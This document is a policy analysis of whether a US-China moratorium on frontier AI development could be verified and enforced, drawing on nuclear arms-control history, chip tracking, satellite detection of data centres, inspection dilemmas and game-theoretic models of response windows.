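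President John F. Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States knew enough "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium" on nuclear tests. He was concerned about secret preparations for tests rather than secret tests. The partial test ban of 1963 had no inspectors, but it covered only tests that were easy to detect from a distance. When the Senate approved it, the American military insisted on staying ready to resume tests in the atmosphere.

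### The alleged Chinese nuclear test

It is not known whether China has broken a more recent promise. DiNanno (2026), the State Department's under secretary for arms control, accused China in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* of secretly testing a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020 and of preparing tests with yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. DiNanno said the Chinese army had used decoupling, setting off a bomb in a large cavern to muffle the shock. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, calls this the first direct American accusation that China has violated the 1996 test ban treaty. Both countries have signed the treaty but neither has ratified it, and it is not yet in force.

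China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless". In *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment*, Shen (2026) told the same conference on 23 February that China had never violated the treaty and that the United States wanted an excuse to resume its own tests. The charge about motive is not absurd, because Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with others, and DiNanno raised the alleged Chinese test while explaining what that phrase meant.

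The organisation that monitors the test ban could neither confirm nor rule out the alleged test. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, first reported that its sensors had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the alleged time. Eleven days later, after American officials had given the exact minute, Floyd (2026) reported two very small seismic events 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the roughly 500 tons at which the system can reliably identify an explosion, and he said that those data alone were not enough to determine their cause with confidence.

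Independent experts were also cautious. Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian organisation that watches for nuclear tests, said the seismic waves were consistent with an explosion, but the signal was weak and came from one station. He thought a natural event was still possible (NPR, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*). In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of one part of the test site from March and June 2020 and found no significant change, although a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left no visible trace.

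SWP takes the accusation more seriously. It cites an American estimate that the event looked like an explosion of 10 tons. Since decoupling in a cavern can muffle an explosion by a factor of 20 to 40, the true yield would have been 200 to 400 tons, which is too large for the experiments that the treaty permits. But that figure assumes the explosion was muffled, which is part of what has to be proved. SWP also suggests that the second signal came from the cavern collapsing. Floyd's coordinates for the two events are about 60 kilometres apart, which would rule this out if they were accurate, but they may not be because the signals were so weak.

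China would have had much to gain from secret nuclear tests. It has conducted 45 tests and the United States 1,054, so each new test would teach China more than it would teach the United States. According to Liang, explosions of less than 100 tons can help make weapons safer or develop simple low-yield ones, and somewhat larger explosions can help improve designs. A halt in AI development would put China in a similar position, behind a rival that already had the results of far more experiments.

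Even if something nuclear did happen, Rodgers and Bermudez suggest that the explanation may be more innocent. China may have wanted to learn what a hidden test looks like so that it could catch others, or a permitted safety experiment may have gone wrong. They also note that the treaty does not define a nuclear test. The United States counts any self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but that threshold is difficult to measure. An AI agreement would face the same problem with a training run that ended just over the limit, or with research whose purpose was debatable.

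The suspicion has already weakened American restraint, whether or not the allegations against China are true. The United States reserved the right to end its moratorium if another state tested, and SWP observes that the allegations might provide a legal justification for doing so. Chinese officials also have grounds for suspicion, because construction at the American test site in Nevada resembles that at China's. The Biden administration invited the other nuclear powers to send observers to Nevada, but China and Russia declined.

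The governments have at least begun to discuss the problem. American officials proposed radiation and seismic sensors in confidential talks with China, according to a September 2026 Wall Street Journal report cited in Kommersant's *WSJ*. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is pushing for each country to visit the other's nuclear sites.

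### Why Washington and Moscow largely kept New START

New START, which came into force in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Both met the limit by the 2018 deadline. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. Neither side is known to have exceeded them by much before the treaty expired in February 2026.

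Inspection was part of the reason. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged data about their weapons, and each could carry out up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Even DiNanno, who calls the treaty deeply flawed, says these measures provided some verification and an equilibrium in deployed strategic weapons. Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of New START or of the two earlier treaties with similar systems. Governments attempted a few serious violations of the nuclear treaties that Baker studied, and the strongest verification systems detected all of them.

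DiNanno contrasts New START with the promises that Washington and Moscow made in 1991 and 1992 to cut their short-range nuclear weapons. Those promises were informal, and no inspectors checked whether they were kept. He accuses Russia of ignoring its promises while the United States kept its own. That is too harsh. By most outside estimates, Russia got rid of a large part of the Soviet stock, though it kept far more of these weapons than the United States did.

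The United States and Russia also had little reason to cheat on New START. A country with 1,550 warheads gains almost nothing from 50 more, so neither government needed to guard much against small violations by the other. Both could modernise the weapons they had, and Russia could develop new ones that the treaty did not cover, including a nuclear-powered torpedo. A moratorium on AI would constrain the United States and China more, because it would stop the work their developers most want to do. It would also leave people who oppose it with fewer legal alternatives.

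### Where AI differs

A secret AI programme could lose control of its own system, a danger that a country secretly exceeding a limit on warheads does not expect from its weapons. The risk might be higher than in an open programme, because a secret one would have fewer outside experts to check its work and would be rushing to finish before anyone noticed. On the other hand, if the other country had really stopped, the secret programme would have no close rival to race against.

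This risk to the cheater should discourage some secret programmes. In the worked example, racing alone is worth 70 to a government that sees a 30% chance of catastrophe, against 60 for a joint halt. If secrecy raises the chance to 50%, cheating is worth only 50. But the history of biological weapons suggests that the risk may not be enough to deter a government. The accident at Sverdlovsk killed Soviet citizens, and the programme continued for more than a decade afterwards. The officials who ran it may have considered those deaths tolerable. Nobody could say that of extinction, but an official who expects AI to cause only local accidents will reason as they did.

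Commercial use would make the purpose of AI work easier to disguise. Nuclear explosions have almost no civilian use, whereas a company can use the same chips to answer customers' questions and to train a new model. Biopreparat used vaccine work as cover in much the same way. The overlap also makes innocent activity look suspicious, as with the badly designed data centre, so it strengthens the insurance motive even when nobody is cheating.

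The most important difference between AI and nuclear weapons may be that a small gain in AI can compound through recursive self-improvement, whereas a hidden warhead helps build the next one only through what its designers learn. If each month of secret work made research 10% faster, research would be about three times as fast after a year. A shortage of chips or new ideas might stop that growth early. If it did not, a violation too small to matter under New START could decide the contest under a moratorium, which increases both the temptation to cheat and the fear that the other side will.

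The temptation to cheat may also grow with time. If some research continued despite the limits that Scher and colleagues propose, better algorithms would make a secret project more powerful each year of the halt, even with a fixed number of chips.

### Whether shared danger removes the motive

Some supporters of a halt argue that a government which understood the danger would have no motive to cheat. The draft by Scher and colleagues opens with a claim from the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. If so, a successful cheater would die with everyone else. The argument also weakens the motive to run a secret programme as insurance, because if each government knows that the other believes this, neither has much reason to suspect the other of cheating.

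The reasoning is sound, but it holds only if the estimated danger is very high. Scher and colleagues hold that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. But in the worked example, a government would still have a motive to cheat for gain unless that chance exceeded 40%. A risk can therefore be large enough to justify a halt but too small to stop a government from cheating on it.

The usual reply is that a shared danger restrains only governments that believe in it. Neither Trump's speeches nor the Chinese safety frameworks show belief in a danger that large. Signing a moratorium would not prove belief either, since Washington might sign to preserve its lead and Beijing to stop that lead from growing. A leader who did believe in the danger would still have to persuade the intelligence agencies and the next leader.

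A government that signed the moratorium might run a secret programme because it fears AI, if it thinks only its own engineers can avoid the danger.

A successful moratorium could revive the temptation to cheat, because its purpose is to give researchers time to make the technology safer. In the worked example, if they lowered the chance of catastrophe from a lone project from 50% to 30%, the value of racing alone would rise from 50 to 70, above the 60 for a joint halt. Two governments that had complied out of fear would then have a reason to break the agreement. They could reduce that risk by sharing their safety research and by agreeing, before they sign, how they would resume development together.

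## Whether a secret programme would be found

Premise 5 of the objection is that nobody would find and respond to a secret programme in time. The chance of finding one depends mainly on its size. A secret programme as large as today's largest AI projects would be hard to miss, but nobody has a reliable way to find a few hundred hidden chips.

### What a large project leaves visible

A frontier project needs specialised chips, buildings, electricity, cooling and skilled people. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 100,000 H100 chips need about 130 megawatts of power, roughly what 100,000 American homes use. Almost all of that power turns into heat, so the site also needs heavy cooling equipment, which usually stands outdoors.

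AI chips are hard to buy unnoticed because so few companies can make them. TSMC of Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Data centres contain many other specialised parts, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that suppliers' records could reveal undeclared sites.

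*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: controlling the sites that owners have declared, tracking new chips from the factory to those sites, and finding existing undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements and conclude that most of the attention goes to declared sites. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

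### Declared sites and new chips

Inspectors at declared sites could start with simple methods. Scher and Thiergart describe visits to count the chips and install cameras, which could begin at once if governments gave inspectors access. But people could keep using existing models during a halt, so inspectors would also have to tell whether a site was using its chips to run those models or to train new ones.

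One way to prevent training would be to divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with only slow connections between the groups. Each group could still send text to users, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model efficiently. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the work an owner had declared and check whether the results matched, though they would need computers that both governments trust. Most of the methods in Scher and Thiergart's catalogue need years of development. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that until they are ready, the authorities can cut the power to any site they cannot check. That would work but also cut off the site's customers, so governments would be reluctant to do it often.

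New chips are fairly easy to track while so few factories can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking each chip until someone installs it in a monitored site, and stopping production at any factory that inspectors cannot track. They think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, because it would be too large and complex. The millions of chips that companies sold before any agreement would be harder to track.

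### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten start from data collected by Epoch AI, which counts about 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate sites that hold 15% of them. A government would locate a larger share, since Epoch looked only for large sites and used only public sources.

Epoch has also traced 15.7 million of the chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.12 million to China, without naming their owners, and the rest to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. That is their rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, ten times the number of chips in the 130 MW example.

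Either government can use satellites to find large sites without the other's permission. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 MW and needs cooling equipment that would look out of place on an ordinary building of its size. In one test, software for detecting data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore treat satellites as reliable above about 10 MW, but they acknowledge that this figure comes from a single open study and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

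Finding a data centre does not reveal what it is used for. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at between 335 and 1,325, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power day and night. Satellites can give inspectors a list of places to visit, but inspectors still need permission to go inside. Below 10 MW the list quickly becomes unmanageable. There are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW, which is roughly the power draw of 100 chips, and millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of electricity.

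These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten say that if a state is trying to, no one can completely rule out a hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger one would be hard to conceal.

How much this matters depends on the limit in the agreement. At the sustained speed assumed earlier for rented H100s, 1,000 chips would reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations proposed by Scher and colleagues in about a month. A site of that size uses about 1 MW, far too little for satellites to identify it reliably. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10²⁷, which 100,000 chips would take most of a year to reach. A higher limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it permits much stronger models.

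A hidden site can break an agreement without giving its owner a decisive lead. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the case for Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China in which AI development continues openly under mutual inspection. Its supporters say that about 99% of the compute relevant to AI sits in large data centres that owners could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones. If 1% of the world's 20.2 million chips stayed hidden, a secret project could have about 200,000. Under Plan A, it would be competing with open projects that had far more compute and were still advancing. The same project would be much more dangerous under a moratorium, because the open projects would have stopped.

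Even the 99% figure depends on honest declarations at the start. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that both governments would have to trust those declarations, the inspectors and their equipment. Supporters of the plan accept that the hidden remainder may be large. *additional research for plan a*, a discussion of the plan, gives a median estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents for a secret project, before accounting for the chance of detection. At 1.3 kilowatts each, that many H100s would need about two gigawatts, so the project would almost certainly have to use many sites.

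### Why the search gets harder every year

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability. If they cut it to a third every year, a capability that takes 100,000 chips today would take 10,000 after about two years and 1,000 after about four. In that time, the site that inspectors had to find would shrink from one as conspicuous as a power station to one that could pass for an office building.

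As the parties lower their limit to keep up, some measures stop working, each at what Koopmanschap and Barten call its "enforcement breaking point". Control of declared sites has no obvious breaking point, because inspectors monitor each chip individually, so a lower limit mainly adds to the cost. Tracking new chips also remains effective, at least until a secret factory becomes feasible. The search for hidden chips does have one, because a smaller site uses less power, needs less cooling and employs fewer people.

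If inspectors track all new chips, a hidden stock of chips cannot grow, and it shrinks as they fail. A secret programme would then depend on its algorithms improving faster than its hardware wore out. This would be easy if the compute required fell by two-thirds every year, since it would then fall tenfold in about two years. If restrictions on research slowed the decline to a quarter each year, a tenfold reduction would take about eight years, and many of the original chips would probably have failed by then. A long halt therefore needs limits on research as well as on chips.

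### Checking that research has stopped

Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the algorithmic innovations behind two models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had produced about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size worldwide.

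Small experiments have limits, however. People who work at AI companies report that many ideas look good in a small test and fail in a large one, and some of the most important innovations help much more in large models than in small ones. A secret team that wanted to advance the state of the art would eventually need a bigger cluster, which would make it easier to detect.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for checking on research. Only eight target secret projects, and most of the others depend on an organisation having declared itself. At a company like OpenAI or DeepSeek, software could scan code for forbidden experiments and report only violations, which would protect the company's other secrets. Auditors could work there full time, as government inspectors have done at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

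One of the checks on declared sites would also hinder secret projects. Inspectors could review training runs on monitored clusters for algorithms that nobody had published or registered. A team that secretly discovered a better method could then not use it on the largest clusters without revealing it, though it could still use it on hidden chips.

Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut worldwide effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, because most scientists and investors obey the law. The ban would greatly reduce research by companies and academics but do little to stop a state that ordered its scientists to continue and protected them from prosecution.

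AI could also remove much of the evidence that comes from the people working on a secret programme. Such a programme now needs both experts and compute, but if AI systems learn to do the research themselves, it will need only compute and perhaps a small staff. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, even for an agreement about research.

### Informants and spies

Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence services would probably be the most effective tools against secret projects. Scher's model for rewarding informants is the US securities regulator, which has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer informants and their families asylum.

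The chance that someone reveals a secret programme depends heavily on how many people know about it and how afraid they are to talk. If each of them independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing it in a given year, a programme known to 1,000 people has a 63% chance of exposure that year. If 100 people know, the chance is below 10%.

The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests that an annual exposure rate of one in a thousand per person is far too high for a closed state. Western governments took 16 years to learn the scale of Biopreparat's work, although the programme employed some 60,000 people at its peak. Even allowing for the many employees who knew only their own small part, the rate may have been closer to one in a million. At that rate, a project with 1,000 people would have a 0.1% chance of being exposed each year. Offering informants rewards and asylum would raise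 the rate, but probably not to American levels while their relatives remained within the government's reach.

Inspectors have long depended on intelligence services to find undeclared nuclear sites. Baker describes how the older safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), designed to check declared sites, missed secret ones in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. After Iraq came close to building a bomb, governments wrote stronger agreements that let inspectors visit suspicious places outside the declared sites. But the agency still gets most of its leads from national intelligence services, which have the spies and satellites. Under the American and Soviet missile treaties, too, inspectors visited declared sites and each country searched for undeclared ones itself.

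The stronger IAEA system has no known major failure, but hardly any state has tested it. Iran is the only country known to have done undeclared nuclear work of concern under it, and inspectors discovered that work. Governments also accept considerable uncertainty. In 2021 the agency was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states with the stronger agreements for undeclared nuclear material or activities.

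Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying limits on large-scale AI training would be no harder than the nuclear verification that governments have already managed. This is persuasive for data centres with tens of thousands of chips, but less persuasive for small research clusters, which produce much less visible evidence than a uranium enrichment plant.

### What each country could see of the other

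The United States and China both have satellites good enough to find each other's large data centres. To find smaller ones they would need other information, and one country reveals more of it than the other.

The United States could learn a lot about the foreign chips in China from American and Taiwanese companies' sales records, although smuggling leaves gaps in them. It would know less about the chips China makes itself. Huawei's chips do not have to pass through TSMC, so the concentrated supply chain that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on gives foreigners little control over them. Huawei's capacity may be only 4% of Nvidia's this year, but that probably amounts to hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents. Inspectors would need access to Chinese chip factories, which are part of an industry Beijing is trying to protect from American sanctions.

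Spies might fill some of the gap, but China is a difficult place for them to work. The Chinese government reportedly killed or imprisoned more than a dozen CIA informants between 2010 and 2012. American intelligence agencies have presumably recovered, but they might not be able to quickly find a well-guarded laboratory with a few hundred staff.

China could find most large American data centres in newspapers, planning documents and company announcements, and American employees talk to journalists more freely than Chinese ones. But the United States has so many more chips that the same percentage error in counting would miss more of them, so Beijing would need a more accurate count than Washington would. Beijing would also want to know what runs in the data centres of the American military and intelligence agencies, which are not in the planning documents.

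Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the United States and China would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home. They assume in their estimates that someone competent and honest has access to utility records, factories and declared sites. Without the other government's cooperation, each country would have to rely mainly on satellites, spies and public records. Those might be enough to find a site with 100,000 chips, but not one with 1,000.

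### What inspectors might learn

Governments sometimes refuse inspectors even when they are not cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the access that reassures one side can endanger the other. Monitoring must reveal enough to catch a cheater, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the two countries cannot make a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

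Their model shows how much monitoring the first condition requires. Let λ be the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the other side detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Let G be the cheater's gain from success, and S the amount that the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or war. If cheating costs little and the periods are short, a government has no reason to cheat as long as

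λ + τ(1 − λ) ≥ λG/S.

Suppose a successful secret programme is worth five times as much to a state as complying with the agreement, and a state that is caught gets nothing. If an attempt has a 5% chance of success in each period, inspectors need at least a 21% chance of detecting it to deter the state from trying. If the chance of success is 15%, they need at least a 71% chance. A programme that improved itself recursively might succeed quickly and gain a great deal, so an AI agreement would need close monitoring.

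Coe and Vaynman use Iraq to show how damaging the second condition can be. Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction after 1996, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors. To be certain he had none, they had to enter his palaces and question the office that ran his personal security, while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. The CIA had already used inspection teams for spying. American officials took his refusals as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. A refusal by China or the United States to open a data centre would be similarly poor evidence of a secret programme.

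Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Spies could easily see a battleship under construction, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft factories could switch between civilian and military work, and Britain did not want foreign inspectors to discover how badly equipped its forces were. A data centre with 100,000 chips is about as easy to see as a battleship, but its purpose is as hard to determine as an aircraft factory's. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies this problem, which arises whenever a technology has both civilian and military uses.

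*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare and monitor large training runs. An inspector who checked such a run might also learn how quickly the country could mobilise its compute, which sites did military work and how its best laboratory trained models. Daley adds that better analysis makes the problem worse, because a government has to consider what its rival's future AI might deduce from records it hands over today. The government may therefore hand over less, which leaves its rival with more doubt and a reason to demand more access.

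A full halt would ease this slightly, because inspectors who find a chip switched off do not need to know what it was running. But they would still learn where the chips were, which would help anyone planning an attack, and they would still have to monitor the chips running existing models.

### American and Chinese attitudes to inspection

American governments have repeatedly demanded inspections that they did not want to host. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles. It later decided that it could not accept them itself, because Soviet inspectors might learn about stealth technology and radar. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors visit any site in a member state at short notice, and the state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no country has ever used this power. When Congress wrote the convention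 into American law in 1998, it allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

Like the United States, China has accepted inspectors mainly where it had little to lose. During the negotiations over the 1996 nuclear test ban, it objected to the use of evidence from other countries' spy satellites and wanted inspections to be harder to approve than the United States did. Under the final text, 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection. In 2002 China became the first of the five recognised nuclear powers to bring one of the IAEA's stronger agreements into force, but its version is narrow and does not cover its weapons programme.

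Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that inspection would be riskier for China, because a closed state has more to hide and its government often runs the sensitive facilities. In AI, though, the United States has the more valuable secrets. A Chinese inspector at a leading American laboratory could learn methods that would save Chinese companies months of work. An American inspector at a Chinese laboratory would probably learn less about training models but more about the Chinese state. Each government therefore has good reason to keep the other's inspectors out.

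The missile negotiators worked around a similar problem. The 1987 treaty concentrated the most intrusive monitoring on one production facility in each country instead of opening every site. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the gate was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also concluded that their generals were objecting more to hide incompetence than to protect real secrets. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make governments more willing to sign arms control agreements.

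The equivalent for AI would be a device that revealed only whether a data centre had broken the rules. Daley calls this property "filterability" and considers it unproven against a determined state. Each government might also accept inspectors from an international agency more readily than its rival's. Baker cites an IAEA statement that nobody has ever substantiated a leak of the confidential information it collects from inspections.

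Even a good device would leave some doubt, and politicians would have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to enforce a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed, and that year's partial ban left out underground tests. Daley recommends that scientists from both countries start testing equipment together before their governments take fixed positions. Scientists spent two decades doing this for the later test ban. AI scientists may have only a few years before better algorithms make a secret project too small for satellites to find.

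## Whether a violation could be answered in time

Discovering a secret programme helps only if the country that discovers it can still do something about it. Premise 5 of the objection can therefore be true even if the inspectors are good, because they may report too late or their government may have no useful way to respond. A 1989 US government paper on verifying START, a nuclear treaty then under negotiation with the Soviet Union, likewise separated collecting information from judging how much a violation matters and from having countermeasures ready in time, as Gan notes.

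The response window is the time a country has to act after a violation begins, before the violator's gain becomes irreversible. For a follower that violates a pause, Gan calculates this as the time the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader, minus the time the leader needs to restart. Suppose the follower would need 8.6 months and the leader needs two to restart. The leader would still be ahead if inspectors found the programme after five months, but ten months would be too late.

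### What it takes to deter a secret advance

Gan's game has a leader and a follower six months behind, which is a fair stand-in for the United States and China. The leader proposes a level of monitoring. If the follower refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and each then chooses whether to pause or secretly advance. When only one advances, the other can resume development if inspectors discover the violation within the response window. If they don't, the cheater keeps its gain.

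The payoffs come from assumed numbers. Each government values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4, and the two would share control equally in a joint pause or an open race. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and a successful breakout is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2 to the cheater.

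| Payoffs before the cost of monitoring | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5 each | Leader 0.6, follower 3.2 |
| Leader advances | Leader 3.2, follower 0.6 | 1.0 each |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A secret advance is worth 0.7 more than compliance if nobody notices. If the other country finds out in time and restarts development, the result is an open race, which is worth 1.0 to the cheater, or 1.5 less than compliance. Cheating therefore has no expected advantage once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

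How much monitoring is needed depends on how long inspectors have to detect a violation. If one country were cheating and inspectors made an average of m findings a month, the chance of at least one finding in w months would be 1 − exp(−mw). For about a 32% chance within 12 months, m has to be about 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. Gan assumes that it costs each country 27m, so the necessary level costs 0.86 and leaves each with 1.64, still better than the 1.0 from racing. Neither would pay more than 1.5, which is all it gains from cooperating. Gan's fourth proposition combines the two requirements. If C is the payoff from a joint pause, T from a successful breakout and R from an open race, and η is the cost of one unit of monitoring, an agreement can hold only if

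ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R)/η.

The left side is the least monitoring that deters cheating, and the right side is the most monitoring a country will pay for. Both countries have to meet both requirements. With Gan's numbers, the two sides are equal when w is 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window, because if the window is any shorter, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

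A 32% chance of discovery deters a government that weighs costs and benefits as Gan assumes, but if a government cheated anyway, its breakout would have about a 68% chance of succeeding at that level of monitoring. To cut this to 10% with a 12-month window, each country would have to spend about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Such deterrence will not much reassure someone who thinks a single successful breakout could end in extinction.

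### Why the window shrinks during a pause

If both countries comply perfectly, neither's models improve, but both can still install more chips to run existing models. In Gan's example, compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every year. If the country that is behind breaks the moratorium in the second year, it starts exactly as far behind as it would have in the first, but it has more computing power to catch up.

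| Months into the pause | Follower's window in months | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Cooperation can hold only until month 18.9, when the window falls below 6.89 months. Inspectors could still provide enough monitoring after that, but neither government would want to pay for it. By month 24, paying for it would leave each country with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Gan proves more generally that a last date for cooperation always arrives if compute keeps growing and everything else stays the same.

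The last date for cooperation is sensitive to the cost of monitoring. If monitoring costs twice as much, the critical window is 13.79 months, longer than the follower's window even on the first day, so no agreement can begin. If it costs half as much, cooperation holds through month 31.8. It could last longer, because Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and after month 31.8 the pause is scheduled to end before a new breakout could succeed. A slow response also brings the last date forward, from month 18.9 to 14.8 if the leader needs a month to restart, and to 10.9 if it needs two.

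The more compute a follower has, the less time there is to respond to a violation. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement could then begin at the baseline monitoring cost, but one could at half that cost, because the critical window would be only 3.45 months. China does not have as much compute as the United States, but an agreement that lifted American chip controls in return for China's signature would help it get closer to the American level.

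### What the dates depend on

The payoffs are illustrative, and Gan says no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. They account for the resources that monitoring takes but not for the danger of letting a rival see too much, which Coe and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control. Findings in the game are also always true, so neither government restarts because of a false alarm. Month 18.9 is therefore an example of how the mechanism works rather than a forecast.

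The game also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, but Gan's own simulation gives reason to doubt this. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for the full 36 months, the follower passes the level at which the leader paused. It then has nobody to learn from and advances far more slowly than the leader can. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. A Chinese breakout of this kind would be decisive only if China could do something irreversible with a temporary lead.

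An American breakout may be the greater danger. Gan assumes a constant 12-month window for a secret advance by the leader rather than deriving it. If the window instead shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, cooperation ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9. China's government would then be the first to run out of time to respond.

The model assumes that compute keeps growing, and this is its most important assumption for anyone drafting a treaty. Gan does not consider an agreed cap on chips, but setting growth to zero in the model's equations gives the follower a window of about 15 months that never shrinks. A cap would add little against a hidden programme, because its stock of chips cannot grow if inspectors track new ones. It would matter more against a government that seized its own declared data centres and used all the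 chips in them.

A cap on compute would work only alongside limits on research. Gan assumes that compute grows fourfold each year, and if algorithms kept improving at their recent rate, they would make up for most of that growth. A cap would also be hard to negotiate, because freezing present stocks would preserve a large American advantage, while letting China catch up in chips would shorten the time to answer a violation, which the cap was meant to protect.

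Safety research is another way to gain time. If both countries commit to the same safety research and inspectors verify it, a joint pause becomes safer and therefore more valuable. Gan estimates that this could reduce the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and extend the agreement to month 25.5. The calculation assumes that only cooperation becomes safer, but a cheater would presumably keep what it had learned, making its breakout safer too.

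### The draft by Scher and colleagues

Two detailed designs address this problem for the United States and China in particular. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would halt development immediately and could last for decades. Within 120 days, each government would have to register every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, with its location and the chips' serial numbers where available, and then update the register every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and approval. Broken chips would still count until inspectors certified their destruction.

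The draft would station inspectors permanently in the declared data centres. Before any training run of more than 10²² operations began, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve it in writing. If inspectors could not tell what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off. The draft also lets its governing council limit the number of AI chips made each year, expressly to prevent a country from building up a stock, withdrawing and racing ahead.

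A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then ordered a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, inspectors would have to be given access within 24 hours. A complaint could therefore lead to an inspection in about a week, a small part of even a six-month window.

The council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and it could order a challenge inspection only if both agreed. A government hiding a data centre could vote against inspecting it. It could also veto a formal finding that it had broken the treaty, and so block any sanctions the council might call for. Under the 1996 nuclear test ban, by contrast, the other council members can outvote the accused. The veto makes the draft easier to sign, but it leaves each country on its own to enforce the treaty against the other.

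Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyberattacks to bombing AI hardware. The party would not need the council's permission, although the council would review the action. The other parties would promise in advance not to treat a proportionate action as aggression.

### Plan A

Plan A, which Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, has a different order of events. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, training takes place only in audited clusters, and research is done openly.

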